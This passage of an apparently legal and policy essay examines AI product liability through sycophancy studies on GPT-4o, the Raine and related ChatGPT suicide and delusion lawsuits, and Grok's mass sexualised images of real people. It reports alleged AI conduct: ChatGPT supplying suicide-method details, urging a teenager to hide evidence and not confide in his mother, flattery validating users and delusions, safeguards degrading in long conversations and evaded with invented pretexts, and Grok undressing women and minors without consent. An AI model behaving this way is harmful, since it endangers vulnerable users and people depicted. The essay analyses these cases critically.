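In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to the approving model were more convinced they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In other experiments by the same team, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit and wrote to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one. Some of this gap may come from the disapproving replies making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been.

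*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in politics. In its three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, the same experiments found no effect from standard models.

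The best evidence against the worry comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers slightly more accurate where a correct answer existed. The researchers had asked 249 experts to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move further apart. Making the model more flattering weakened the benefit but did not leave people further apart than having no conversation.

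These findings can probably be reconciled. A flattering model can still mention a fact that someone has overlooked in an investment problem. When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the model has only the user's account, so it is less able to correct that account if it is one-sided. Flattery is likely to do the most damage to personal advice, a use of ChatGPT that OpenAI says it had not made a primary focus at the time.

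Longer exposure to a flattering model had small effects. In a study of 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with a model over three weeks. Those assigned the flattering model ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those assigned the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent about as much time with other people and were no less humble about their opinions.

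None of these researchers tested the April version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in the preprint of their article that the GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024. Their results are therefore better evidence about the ordinary flattery that people were already getting than about the April update.

### Enjoying praise and relying on it

A person's preference between two replies shows which one they like more, but it doesn't show what they expect the reply to be. The man with the restaurant plan enjoys hearing that his plan is brilliant because he assumes the chatbot has considered it and thinks well of it. If he learned the chatbot said the same about most plans, the compliment would mean little to him. His thumbs-up doesn't reflect this mistake because he doesn't yet know he has made it.

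There is some evidence that people do make this mistake. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants described the approving model as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought flattering chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. People can recognise heavy flattery when asked about it directly. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants easily told very sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. But people can't work out which of a chatbot's compliments they deserve just from knowing that it flatters.

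Whether the update went against a user's intent depends on what the user asked for. The update suited users who wanted cheering up, but those who asked for an honest opinion didn't get one, even if they liked the answer.

The expectations standard gives a clearer result. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness most often. In another of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, people valued emotional support and validation much more from those close to them than from AI, but valued information and practical advice about equally from both. OpenAI had also encouraged people to expect frankness. Joanne Jang, who worked on its models' behaviour, said in the article on techyes that users should not have to "carefully engineer their prompt" to stop the model from simply agreeing with them. And OpenAI did not announce the change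 in advance, so people used to GPT-4o found that its behaviour had changed while its name had stayed the same.

OpenAI could answer that all leading models flatter their users, so an ordinary user should expect it. Cheng and colleagues did find that 11 models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. This resembles the argument that drivers in 2019 could not expect features that few cars had, and it has the same weakness, since most people have never compared their chatbot with a human adviser. It partly answers complaints about ordinary compliments, which are rarely a safety problem anyway, but it is a much weaker defense of a model that fuels anger or urges impulsive action. In those conversations, the April version was probably less safe than an ordinary user could reasonably expect.

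### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some people had a lasting preference for GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A report collected in Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* called the model a "fan-favorite" and gave 16 February as the date when outside developers would lose access to one version.

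These users were attached to later versions of GPT-4o, not to the April update, which lasted only a few days. Their liking for a warm chatbot is hard to dismiss as a passing mood, because they had used the model for months, tried its successor and wanted the old one back. By the standard of the user's intent, OpenAI wronged them. Product liability law would not help them, because it protects expectations about safety, not about whether a favourite product will stay on sale. Their attachment also does not show that the model was giving them good advice.

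### What it would have cost to wait

The safer alternative in April 2025 was to keep the version of GPT-4o already running in ChatGPT. It needed no new technology, and OpenAI went back to it in about a day. The main drawback would have been delaying the memory improvements, the fresher data, and whatever else the trial users had liked. OpenAI could have used the time to retrain the model with less weight on users' ratings.

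The benefit is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a count of the people the update harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If all of them had received the update and it had led one in a million to do something seriously harmful, that would be 500 people. The older version flattered people too, so keeping it would have prevented only the additional harm. Even so, a delay of a few weeks seems a small drawback. The update fails the risk-utility test unless its improvements were far more valuable than OpenAI has suggested.

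The risk was foreseeable, though it is easier to see in hindsight and OpenAI had good test results and only a vague complaint from its testers. Researchers had already found that people's ratings can favour agreement over truth, and had published tests for sycophancy that OpenAI could have run before the launch.

Those tests might not have settled the matter. When Naveed and Fain ran several of them, they found that models can flatter in one way and not in another. Their ordinary model held on to correct answers much better than the flattering versions did. Yet when users said they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive about 95% of the time, slightly more often than the flattering versions' feedback did. A single test of whether the model gave in to wrong answers could have missed this. The testers who thought the model felt off had noticed something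 that OpenAI's measurements did not detect, and waiting to find out what it was would have had little downside.

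## The ChatGPT suicide and delusion lawsuits

The first large group of lawsuits over deaths and delusions linked to ChatGPT is about GPT-4o, which was available in ChatGPT for most of the time between May 2024 and February 2026. The best-known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its unusually flattering update, so the case concerns the model's ordinary behaviour. His parents say ChatGPT coached him towards his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it, and no court has decided who is right.

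### What Adam Raine's parents allege

The parents' account comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. Everything in it is an allegation, although much of it quotes Adam's chats. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. In late autumn he told it that he felt lonely and empty, and in December he said he found it calming to know he could kill himself. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

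The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, sometimes along with crisis resources. When it withheld information, he could get it by giving an innocent reason for asking, and they say the chatbot had suggested such a reason to him. He told it about four suicide attempts in March and April and sent photographs of his injuries. It once advised him how to hide a mark.

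Some of the alleged replies discouraged him from getting help. After he had a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. In their last conversation, a few hours before his mother found him, it assessed his preparations and kept talking.

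The Raines also say OpenAI had the information it needed to step in. Its moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. ChatGPT's memory included his age. But the software gave his final photograph a self-harm score of 0%, so a safeguard that checked each message separately would have missed it.

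### What OpenAI's guidance said about self-harm

The Raines rely heavily on OpenAI's written guidance, which changed twice before Adam died. In 2022 the company listed self-harm as inappropriate content and told its assistant to refuse requests for such content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The guideline they reproduce is narrower, covering content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". That plainly includes a request for encouragement, but less clearly includes a teenager saying he wants to die.

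In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published the first Model Spec. OpenAI now wanted the model to let users feel heard in conversations about mental health, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources where applicable. The model "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI changed "should not" to "never". It also left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. According to the Raines' own quotations, OpenAI also told the model in that version not to encourage or enable self-harm and to avoid normalising harmful behaviour.

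They allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking, and point out that Adam's use rose steeply after the February revision. The timing is weak evidence, since a worsening crisis would also explain the rise. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect users, since someone who confides that they want to die and gets a flat refusal could feel rejected and stop looking for help.

The Raines also give two dates for when OpenAI dropped the refusal rule, May 2024 in most of the complaint and February 2025 in their risk-utility argument. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI dropped the rule before Adam became a regular user. The old rule could still show that a safer design was possible, but his chats would not show how he would have fared under it.

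### How the Raines plead the two tests

The Raines argue that GPT-4o was defective under both of California's tests. Under the consumer expectations test, they argue that a reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot not to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him instructions and encouragement for suicide during a crisis. They say a reasonable consumer would also expect its safety features not to "degrade" during normal use.

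On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The Raines also cite the safety test report that OpenAI published with GPT-5. As they read it, GPT-4o scored 100% on instructions for self-harm when testers sent single prompts, but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI knew about the problem while Adam was alive, but the documents don't prove this, since OpenAI published both after his death.

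Their risk-utility argument is that the danger to teenagers was severe and that OpenAI already had the means to reduce it. ChatGPT refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books, for example, so OpenAI knew how to make a model refuse. But recognising someone in danger is harder than recognising a request for a book, and the software may not have been able to do it reliably, though Adam allegedly stated his intentions very plainly.

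They name several alternative designs:

- refusals of questions about suicide methods that users cannot get around;
- automatic endings for conversations about self-harm, with a referral to human help;
- alerts to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- age checks, parental consent and parental controls.

They also say that OpenAI should have written consistent instructions and tested the model for longer. In a separate claim for failure to warn, they argue that a clear warning about dependency and the limits of the safeguards would have let them monitor or prevent Adam's use of ChatGPT.

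National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a difficulty for any argument about alternative designs. Nobody programs a language model's individual replies, and even its developers often can't explain precisely why it chose certain words, so an engineer can't identify a faulty line of code and propose a better one. This difficulty is smaller for the Raines than for someone who objects to a model's tone, because age checks, alerts and a filter that ends conversations can all be built outside the model.

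A filter would still make mistakes. The Raines cite OpenAI's figure that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 involves a real danger and that the tool correctly classifies 99.8% of dangerous conversations and 99.8% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it would catch 998 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. It would also wrongly flag 1,998 of the other 999,000, so about two-thirds of the conversations it stopped would be harmless. That may be acceptable if a mistake only interrupts a novelist. A mistaken alert to a parent is more serious, especially for a child who is unsafe at home.

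In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. The Raines deny that ChatGPT was ever restrictive. If Altman was right, his statement helps both sides, since it shows that OpenAI could make the product more cautious and that doing so made it worse for other users.

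### OpenAI's defences and the replies

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It said the Raines had quoted selectively from the chats, and it gave the court full transcripts under seal. The public therefore has only the family's extracts and the company's description of the rest.

One of OpenAI's defences is that Adam misused ChatGPT by violating the company's usage policies, which prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said it was amazing that OpenAI would blame Adam for violating its terms.

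The misuse defence is weak against the design claim. In California, a manufacturer must design for reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. OpenAI can hardly say it did not foresee conversations with suicidal people, because it had written instructions for how its model should talk to them. It also prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm while telling the model never to leave a conversation about it. Tesla similarly advised drivers not to use Autosteer on certain roads but let them switch it on there. Misuse might still affect the damages, since jurors can divide the fault, as they did between Tesla and the driver.

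OpenAI's second defence is that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to contact crisis services or people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Raines reply that these messages created a false impression of safety while the chatbot kept engaging with him. Both accounts could be accurate, since by the Raines' count ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, far more than the number of referrals OpenAI cites. A referral does little good if the chatbot then supplies what the user asked for or advises him not to confide in his mother.

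Causation may be OpenAI's strongest defence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. OpenAI adds that he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. The Raines themselves quote a message in which he says he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so ChatGPT was not the origin of his suicidal thoughts.

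But the Raines don't have to prove that it was. They allege that the design was a "substantial factor" in his death, which it could have been even if he was already in danger. Their best evidence is probably the replies that discouraged him from letting his family know, because those replies may have removed a chance for someone to step in. The information about methods is probably weaker evidence, because OpenAI could say it was available elsewhere. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then die by suicide. That figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped cause any one death, because some users of such a popular product would die by suicide regardless of its replies.

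OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product. In the California cases it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", which would take it outside strict liability. It made the same argument to a federal court in October 2026, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarizes OpenAI's position as being that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one". The families answer that they are challenging design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. Judge Conway accepted a similar argument about Character.AI. If OpenAI wins this point, the Raines will be left with their negligence claims.

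Free speech may also come up. In one of the Florida suits, a widow has argued that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has also told that court that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That would be harder to argue about Adam, who allegedly announced his plans repeatedly.

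### The coordinated cases, *Lyons* and the states

California allows one judge to manage related lawsuits from different counties. Judge Stephen Murphy brought together twelve suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a judge took over the group and barred further disputes over the pleadings in the meantime. This is partly why there has been so little law to report.

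Some plaintiffs are bereaved, and others say ChatGPT harmed them directly, including by reinforcing delusions. Zane Shamblin, whose parents are suing, was 23 when he died (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025), so age checks and alerts to parents would not have helped him. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. By then OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the complaints are no longer only about that model.

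A related case is going ahead in federal court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut, after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. A suit over his mother's death is part of the Californian group, while Soelberg's estate sued over his own death in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss *Lyons* or pause it in favour of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that the state case might not resolve everything in the federal one, partly because the risk that a user will harm himself differs from the risk that he will harm others, and a company may know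 about only one of them. He did not rule on whether GPT-4o was defective.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated suits. Florida had sued in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise the main charge as being that OpenAI claimed without foundation that its harmful products were safe. The states cite OpenAI's assurances to parents and the age ratings of 12 and 13 it gave its app. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

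The states' main charge is closer to the consumer expectations test than to the risk-utility test, because it concerns what OpenAI led people to believe. OpenAI might therefore satisfy the states on this point by making more modest claims, without changing the chatbot.

No court in these cases has ruled on whether ChatGPT is defective. In February 2026, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. As of 1 December, the courts in the Californian cases had not decided whether ChatGPT is a product, and no trial date seems to be public.

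### Why the written guidance cuts both ways

OpenAI's guidance is evidence of what the company intended, but it supports different conclusions about different alleged replies.

| Alleged behaviour | Guidance in February 2025 | Did the model follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave information about suicide methods | Must not encourage or enable self-harm | No |
| Discouraged Adam from telling his mother | Encourage users to consider seeking support | No |
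| Said he did not owe his parents his survival | Acknowledge feelings, but don't normalise harmful behaviour | Probably not |
| Referred him to crisis services | Provide crisis resources when appropriate | Yes |
| Stayed in the conversation after explicit threats | Never change or quit the conversation | Yes |

When the model broke OpenAI's guidance, it acted against the company's stated intent, and an alignment researcher would have good reason to call that misalignment. The Raines' complaint about the responses that followed the guidance is about the guidance itself, because in those responses the model was aligned with OpenAI. They can ask jurors whether a rule against leaving the conversation did more harm, on balance, than a rule that referred the user to a person would have.

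The Raines mostly argue that the model followed its instructions. They say it was "functioning exactly as designed" and that its replies fit the February Spec's pattern of acknowledging the user's feelings, offering reassurance and continuing to talk. This argument fits the replies' general structure but is much less convincing about their content. OpenAI suggested reassurances such as praising someone for reaching out, and nothing the Raines quote from the Spec encourages the model to help a boy hide his injuries.

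The plaintiffs have an obvious reason to argue that OpenAI made a deliberate choice, because they are asking for punitive damages and a deliberate choice makes OpenAI look worse than an accident would. But their design defect claim does not depend on that argument. If the model broke its rules, they can still argue that OpenAI sold a design whose safeguards failed in long conversations, and that it should have added a filter or at least warned people.

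OpenAI therefore has an awkward choice. It can show that its rules were sensible and that the model broke them, but this concedes that the product didn't work as the company intended. Defending the model's behaviour as faithful to the rules would instead invite jurors to judge the rules. OpenAI could combine the two by defending its decision to keep suicidal users talking and admitting that some replies were failures, while denying that those failures caused Adam's death. That is probably the most accurate position on the available evidence, but OpenAI's defence would then depend on the argument about causation.

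Using guidance this way could discourage companies from publishing it. If a developer writes down how its model should treat suicidal users, their families can quote that guidance in court, whereas a developer that writes nothing can say it never decided. But this risk is limited. Character Technologies seems to have left much less evidence of what it wanted in such conversations, but Garcia's claims survived because they concerned missing safeguards. A company with no rule for a foreseeable crisis would also find it hard to prove that its design's benefits outweighed the danger.

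### Whether jurors could rely on everyday expectations

Whether *Raine* meets *Soule*'s standard of everyday experience may depend on how the judge describes the case.

The family's lawyers can say that a boy told ChatGPT he had tried to kill himself, asked for help doing it, and got help. Nobody needs an engineer to know that a homework tool shouldn't do that, just as nobody needs one to know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight. OpenAI could instead describe months of conversation about schoolwork, philosophy and despair, in which the model had to weigh ambiguous messages, remembered details and innocent explanations. Described that way, the case looks more like the wheel bracket in *Soule*.

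A sensible judge might divide the claim. Jurors seem able to decide from common sense whether a chatbot should give suicide instructions to a 16-year-old who has described his own attempts. They are less able to judge how much warmth, memory or agreement is safe, or to assess the Raines' claim that safeguards should not degrade. Most users don't know what the safeguards are, but they might reasonably expect a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in its first reply to still refuse it hundreds of replies later.

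The delusion cases are harder. Soelberg's estate argues in *Lyons* that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions" and put family members at risk. Almost anyone would agree with that claim as worded, but a chatbot can't check whether someone is being followed, and people have little experience of how software should respond to a frightened user whose story might be true. A judge would therefore have better grounds for sending that case to the jury under the risk-utility test alone.

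The choice of test matters because only the risk-utility test would let OpenAI use experts to defend the design's benefits. But unlike Mallory Harcourt, the Raines have pleaded both tests, so losing on the consumer expectations test would not end their case.

### The four questions applied to Adam Raine's conversations

These answers assume that the family's extracts are fair, which the sealed transcripts might disprove.

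ChatGPT acted against OpenAI's written intent when it gave Adam information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother, but not when it stayed in the conversation. If the 73.5% score is right, these failures were not rare accidents. OpenAI kept GPT-4o on the market after publishing the score, and from then on it is harder to say that the company merely failed to get what it wanted.

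Adam's intent was divided. ChatGPT often did what he literally asked. But when he wrote that he wanted someone to find the evidence and stop him, the chatbot asked him to keep the evidence hidden. That reply worked against the clearest wish to live in the quoted messages. It is stronger evidence of misalignment with a user than anything in Sewell Setzer's last conversation with the Daenerys character.

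ChatGPT was almost certainly less safe than an ordinary parent or teenager could expect. Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, told reporters that his family had felt their son was "totally safe" with it. He is suing OpenAI, so he is not neutral, but many parents who see their child using ChatGPT for schoolwork probably assume the same.

The best candidate for a safer design is also the narrowest. OpenAI could have made the model refuse to discuss suicide methods with anyone who had disclosed suicidal thoughts, while continuing to talk to them and urging them to tell someone. Other users would have lost very little. It is less clear that ending every conversation about suicide would do more good than harm, because some people may have nobody else to talk to at the time. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed something in between, in which the chatbot immediately says it isn't human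 and directs the user to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

Suzanne Adams was only a bystander, as far as the lawsuits show, and her son may have got the agreement he wanted from ChatGPT. OpenAI's rule against flattery counts against the chatbot's alleged replies, but the rule is not about her. Under the risk-utility test, jurors could count her death directly among the dangers of a design that let ChatGPT agree with a paranoid man, and consider how hard it would have been to make the model question him.

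## Grok's sexualised images of real people

In the last days of 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok complied and posted the results publicly. The users mostly got what they asked for, and the people harmed were those in the photographs. xAI has since become part of Musk's SpaceX and is now called SpaceXSI.

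### What Grok allowed

Users could tag Grok's X account under another person's post and tell it to change the photo, and Grok would reply publicly with the altered picture. At first only paying users could do this, but xAI opened the feature to everyone in late December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

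The trend may have begun harmlessly. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* cites the detection company Copyleaks, which believes adult performers started it by asking Grok for sexual pictures of themselves. Other users then realised the same request worked on anybody's photo.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the 4.4 million through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

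The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group extrapolated this to about 3 million of 4.6 million images. The sampling error on 65% is less than one percentage point, so chance does not explain the gap between the two estimates. The group also counted men, children, and anyone in swimwear or underwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which suggests a total of about 23,000, or between 19,000 and 28,000 with sampling error.

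Neither method could detect consent, so both totals include an unknown number of pictures that people requested of themselves. But even if half the women in the lower estimate had consented, 900,000 images would still have been made without consent.

### Restrictions and investigations

On 8 January X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images. The following week it said the account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It is unclear how widely this applied. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters story, xAI blocked such images "where it's illegal". Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards,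 and that Grok's own app and website still made sexual images in private. In February, Reuters journalists found that Grok would sexualise people even after users warned it that those people did not consent.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists further formal investigations by the European Commission and by British and Irish regulators.

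Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies on 23 November 2026. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, a claim that does not depend on the companies having promised anything.

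### The design-defect suits

At least three American lawsuits claim that Grok's design was defective. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York on 15 January. On 23 January the law firm Berger Montague filed a proposed class action in California on behalf of a South Carolina woman identified as Jane Doe. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued over sexual images of them as minors, and their claims include strict liability and negligence for design defect, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*.

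Doe posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini. She reported the picture several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it.

In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), her lawyers rely on the risk-utility test and do not mention consumers' expectations. (In one paragraph they allege that the benefits of Grok's design outweigh its risks, presumably by mistake.) They name these alternative designs, several of which they say Google and OpenAI already use:

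- filtering sexual and abusive images out of the training data;
- paying outside experts to attack the safeguards before release, known as red teaming;
- blocking prompts that are likely to produce such images;
- forbidding them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request;
- checking each finished image with a classifier before anyone sees it;
- stopping Grok from posting such images publicly, and having it delete them when the person pictured asks.

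They plead a manufacturing defect as a fallback, but they identify no intended design from which Grok departed.

xAI has mostly contested where the American cases should be heard. It sued St. Clair in Texas, claiming that she broke X's user agreement by suing in New York. In July a New York judge refused to halt the transfer to Texas of what appears to be her case, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). The Californian judge denied xAI's request to pause the class action or send it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). No court seems to have ruled on whether Grok's design was defective.

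xAI has said more about the substance in London, where Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, is suing over sexualised images of her. Her claims are for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, not product liability, but they too concern how the company designed and trained Grok. The company says it removed the images that broke its terms. It argues that sensible viewers would recognise the rest as fictitious, and that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato answers that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls.

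If she is right, xAI supplied some of the content itself. That could matter in America too, where Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for hosting what their users post. Users supplied the requests and often the photos, but Grok made the pictures. The teenagers' suit could test the limits of Section 230's protection, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

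### What *Elmore* gives a bystander

A product can hurt people who never bought or used it, but section 402A refers only to users and consumers. Its drafters left open whether anyone else could claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the Supreme Court of California decided that bystanders could.

Sandra Elmore's new Rambler station wagon had gone 2,751 miles when a driver behind her saw sparks under it. The car swerved across the road and hit Anna May Waters's vehicle. An engineer thought the drive shaft had dropped because of loose fastenings or metal failure. The trial judge dismissed both women's claims, and the state's highest court reinstated them.

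Justice Peters reasoned that strict liability does not depend on a contract or any promise of safety, so it did not matter that the maker had promised Waters nothing. He thought that bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, while the driver coming the other way usually can't.

His reasoning applies especially well to one of the people now suing xAI. The class action has grown to four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Three used X, and the company argues that they accepted its terms by clicking a button marked "Got it". The fourth, known as South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor, and she could hardly have controlled which chatbot he used.

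*Elmore* establishes who can sue but does not explain how to judge a design when the user and the bystander want opposite things. Elmore and Waters both wanted the drive shaft to stay attached. But a man who asks Grok to put a stranger in a bikini, and gets the picture, has got what he expected. New York's highest court, in a definition that Baldocchi quotes, still describes a defective product as one in a condition "not reasonably contemplated by the ultimate consumer". Read literally, that wording could defeat St. Clair's claim, because the users who made the pictures contemplated this result.

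The kind of harm Doe claims is another obstacle, because Section 402A covers physical harm and she claims distress, damage to her reputation, loss of privacy and about five hours of unpaid work. A court could agree that the design was defective and still award her nothing under strict liability. This may be why her lawyers added nine other claims, including defamation and intrusion into private affairs.

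### Misuse, or a product working as intended

By Christiano's definition, Grok was usually aligned with the person making the request. One exception came in August 2025, when a reporter asked Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, for pictures of Taylor Swift and received topless videos without asking for nudity.

Some of the people pictured were also Grok's users. When Doe complained to Grok, it replied that it had not made the picture and could not edit images. St. Clair alleges that Grok told her it would stop, then made many more images of her. Grok did what other users wanted against the wishes of these two women, and a standard based on "the user's intent" cannot settle which user's request should prevail.

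xAI's intent can be read in two ways. One reading is that it wanted a permissive product and built one. It advertised Grok's "rebellious streak", sold a "spicy" mode, and instructed the model in its published system prompt that, unless told otherwise, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". The other reading is that xAI never wanted anyone to sexualise people without their consent. X claimed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, and in July 2026 xAI sued a man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

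The first reading fits the design better, because xAI gave its permissive instruction to the model and addressed its prohibitions to users. But Grok was not misaligned with the developer's intent under either reading. Under the first, it did what xAI wanted, and under the second, users caused harm that they intended and xAI did not, which Shah and colleagues call misuse.

Images of children are the clearest exception, because a separate safety prompt prohibited Grok from creating child sexual abuse material, even fictional material. Any such image therefore went against its developer's written instructions. The 101 sexualised images of children in the sample don't show how often this happened, because the researchers counted swimwear as sexualised.

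### What the person pictured could expect

A court could repair the expectations test by asking what the person in the photograph would expect. *Elmore* gives some support to this approach, since Peters did not require any promise to the bystander. A woman who posts a holiday photo knows that a stranger might misuse it, but she would not expect the network's own chatbot to undress her at that stranger's request and publish the result. Under this version of the test, Grok was less safe in early January than she could reasonably expect.

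People's expectations change as they learn how a product behaves. By the middle of January, anyone who read the news knew what Grok would do with a photo. If an expectation is only a prediction, a company can lower the standard it has to meet by behaving badly for long enough. The judges in *Barker* saw much the same flaw in comment i. The EU's general liability rule avoids this by using what people are *entitled* to expect, but a judge then has to base the standard on something other than what people actually expect.

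xAI's defence in London relies on a different expectation, that of privacy, which it says nobody has in an obvious fake. Doe's picture carried no mark showing that it was fake, and she feared that her employer would believe it. Even a picture that fools nobody can humiliate the person in it, so what viewers believe is only part of the harm.

### Which safeguards were worth having

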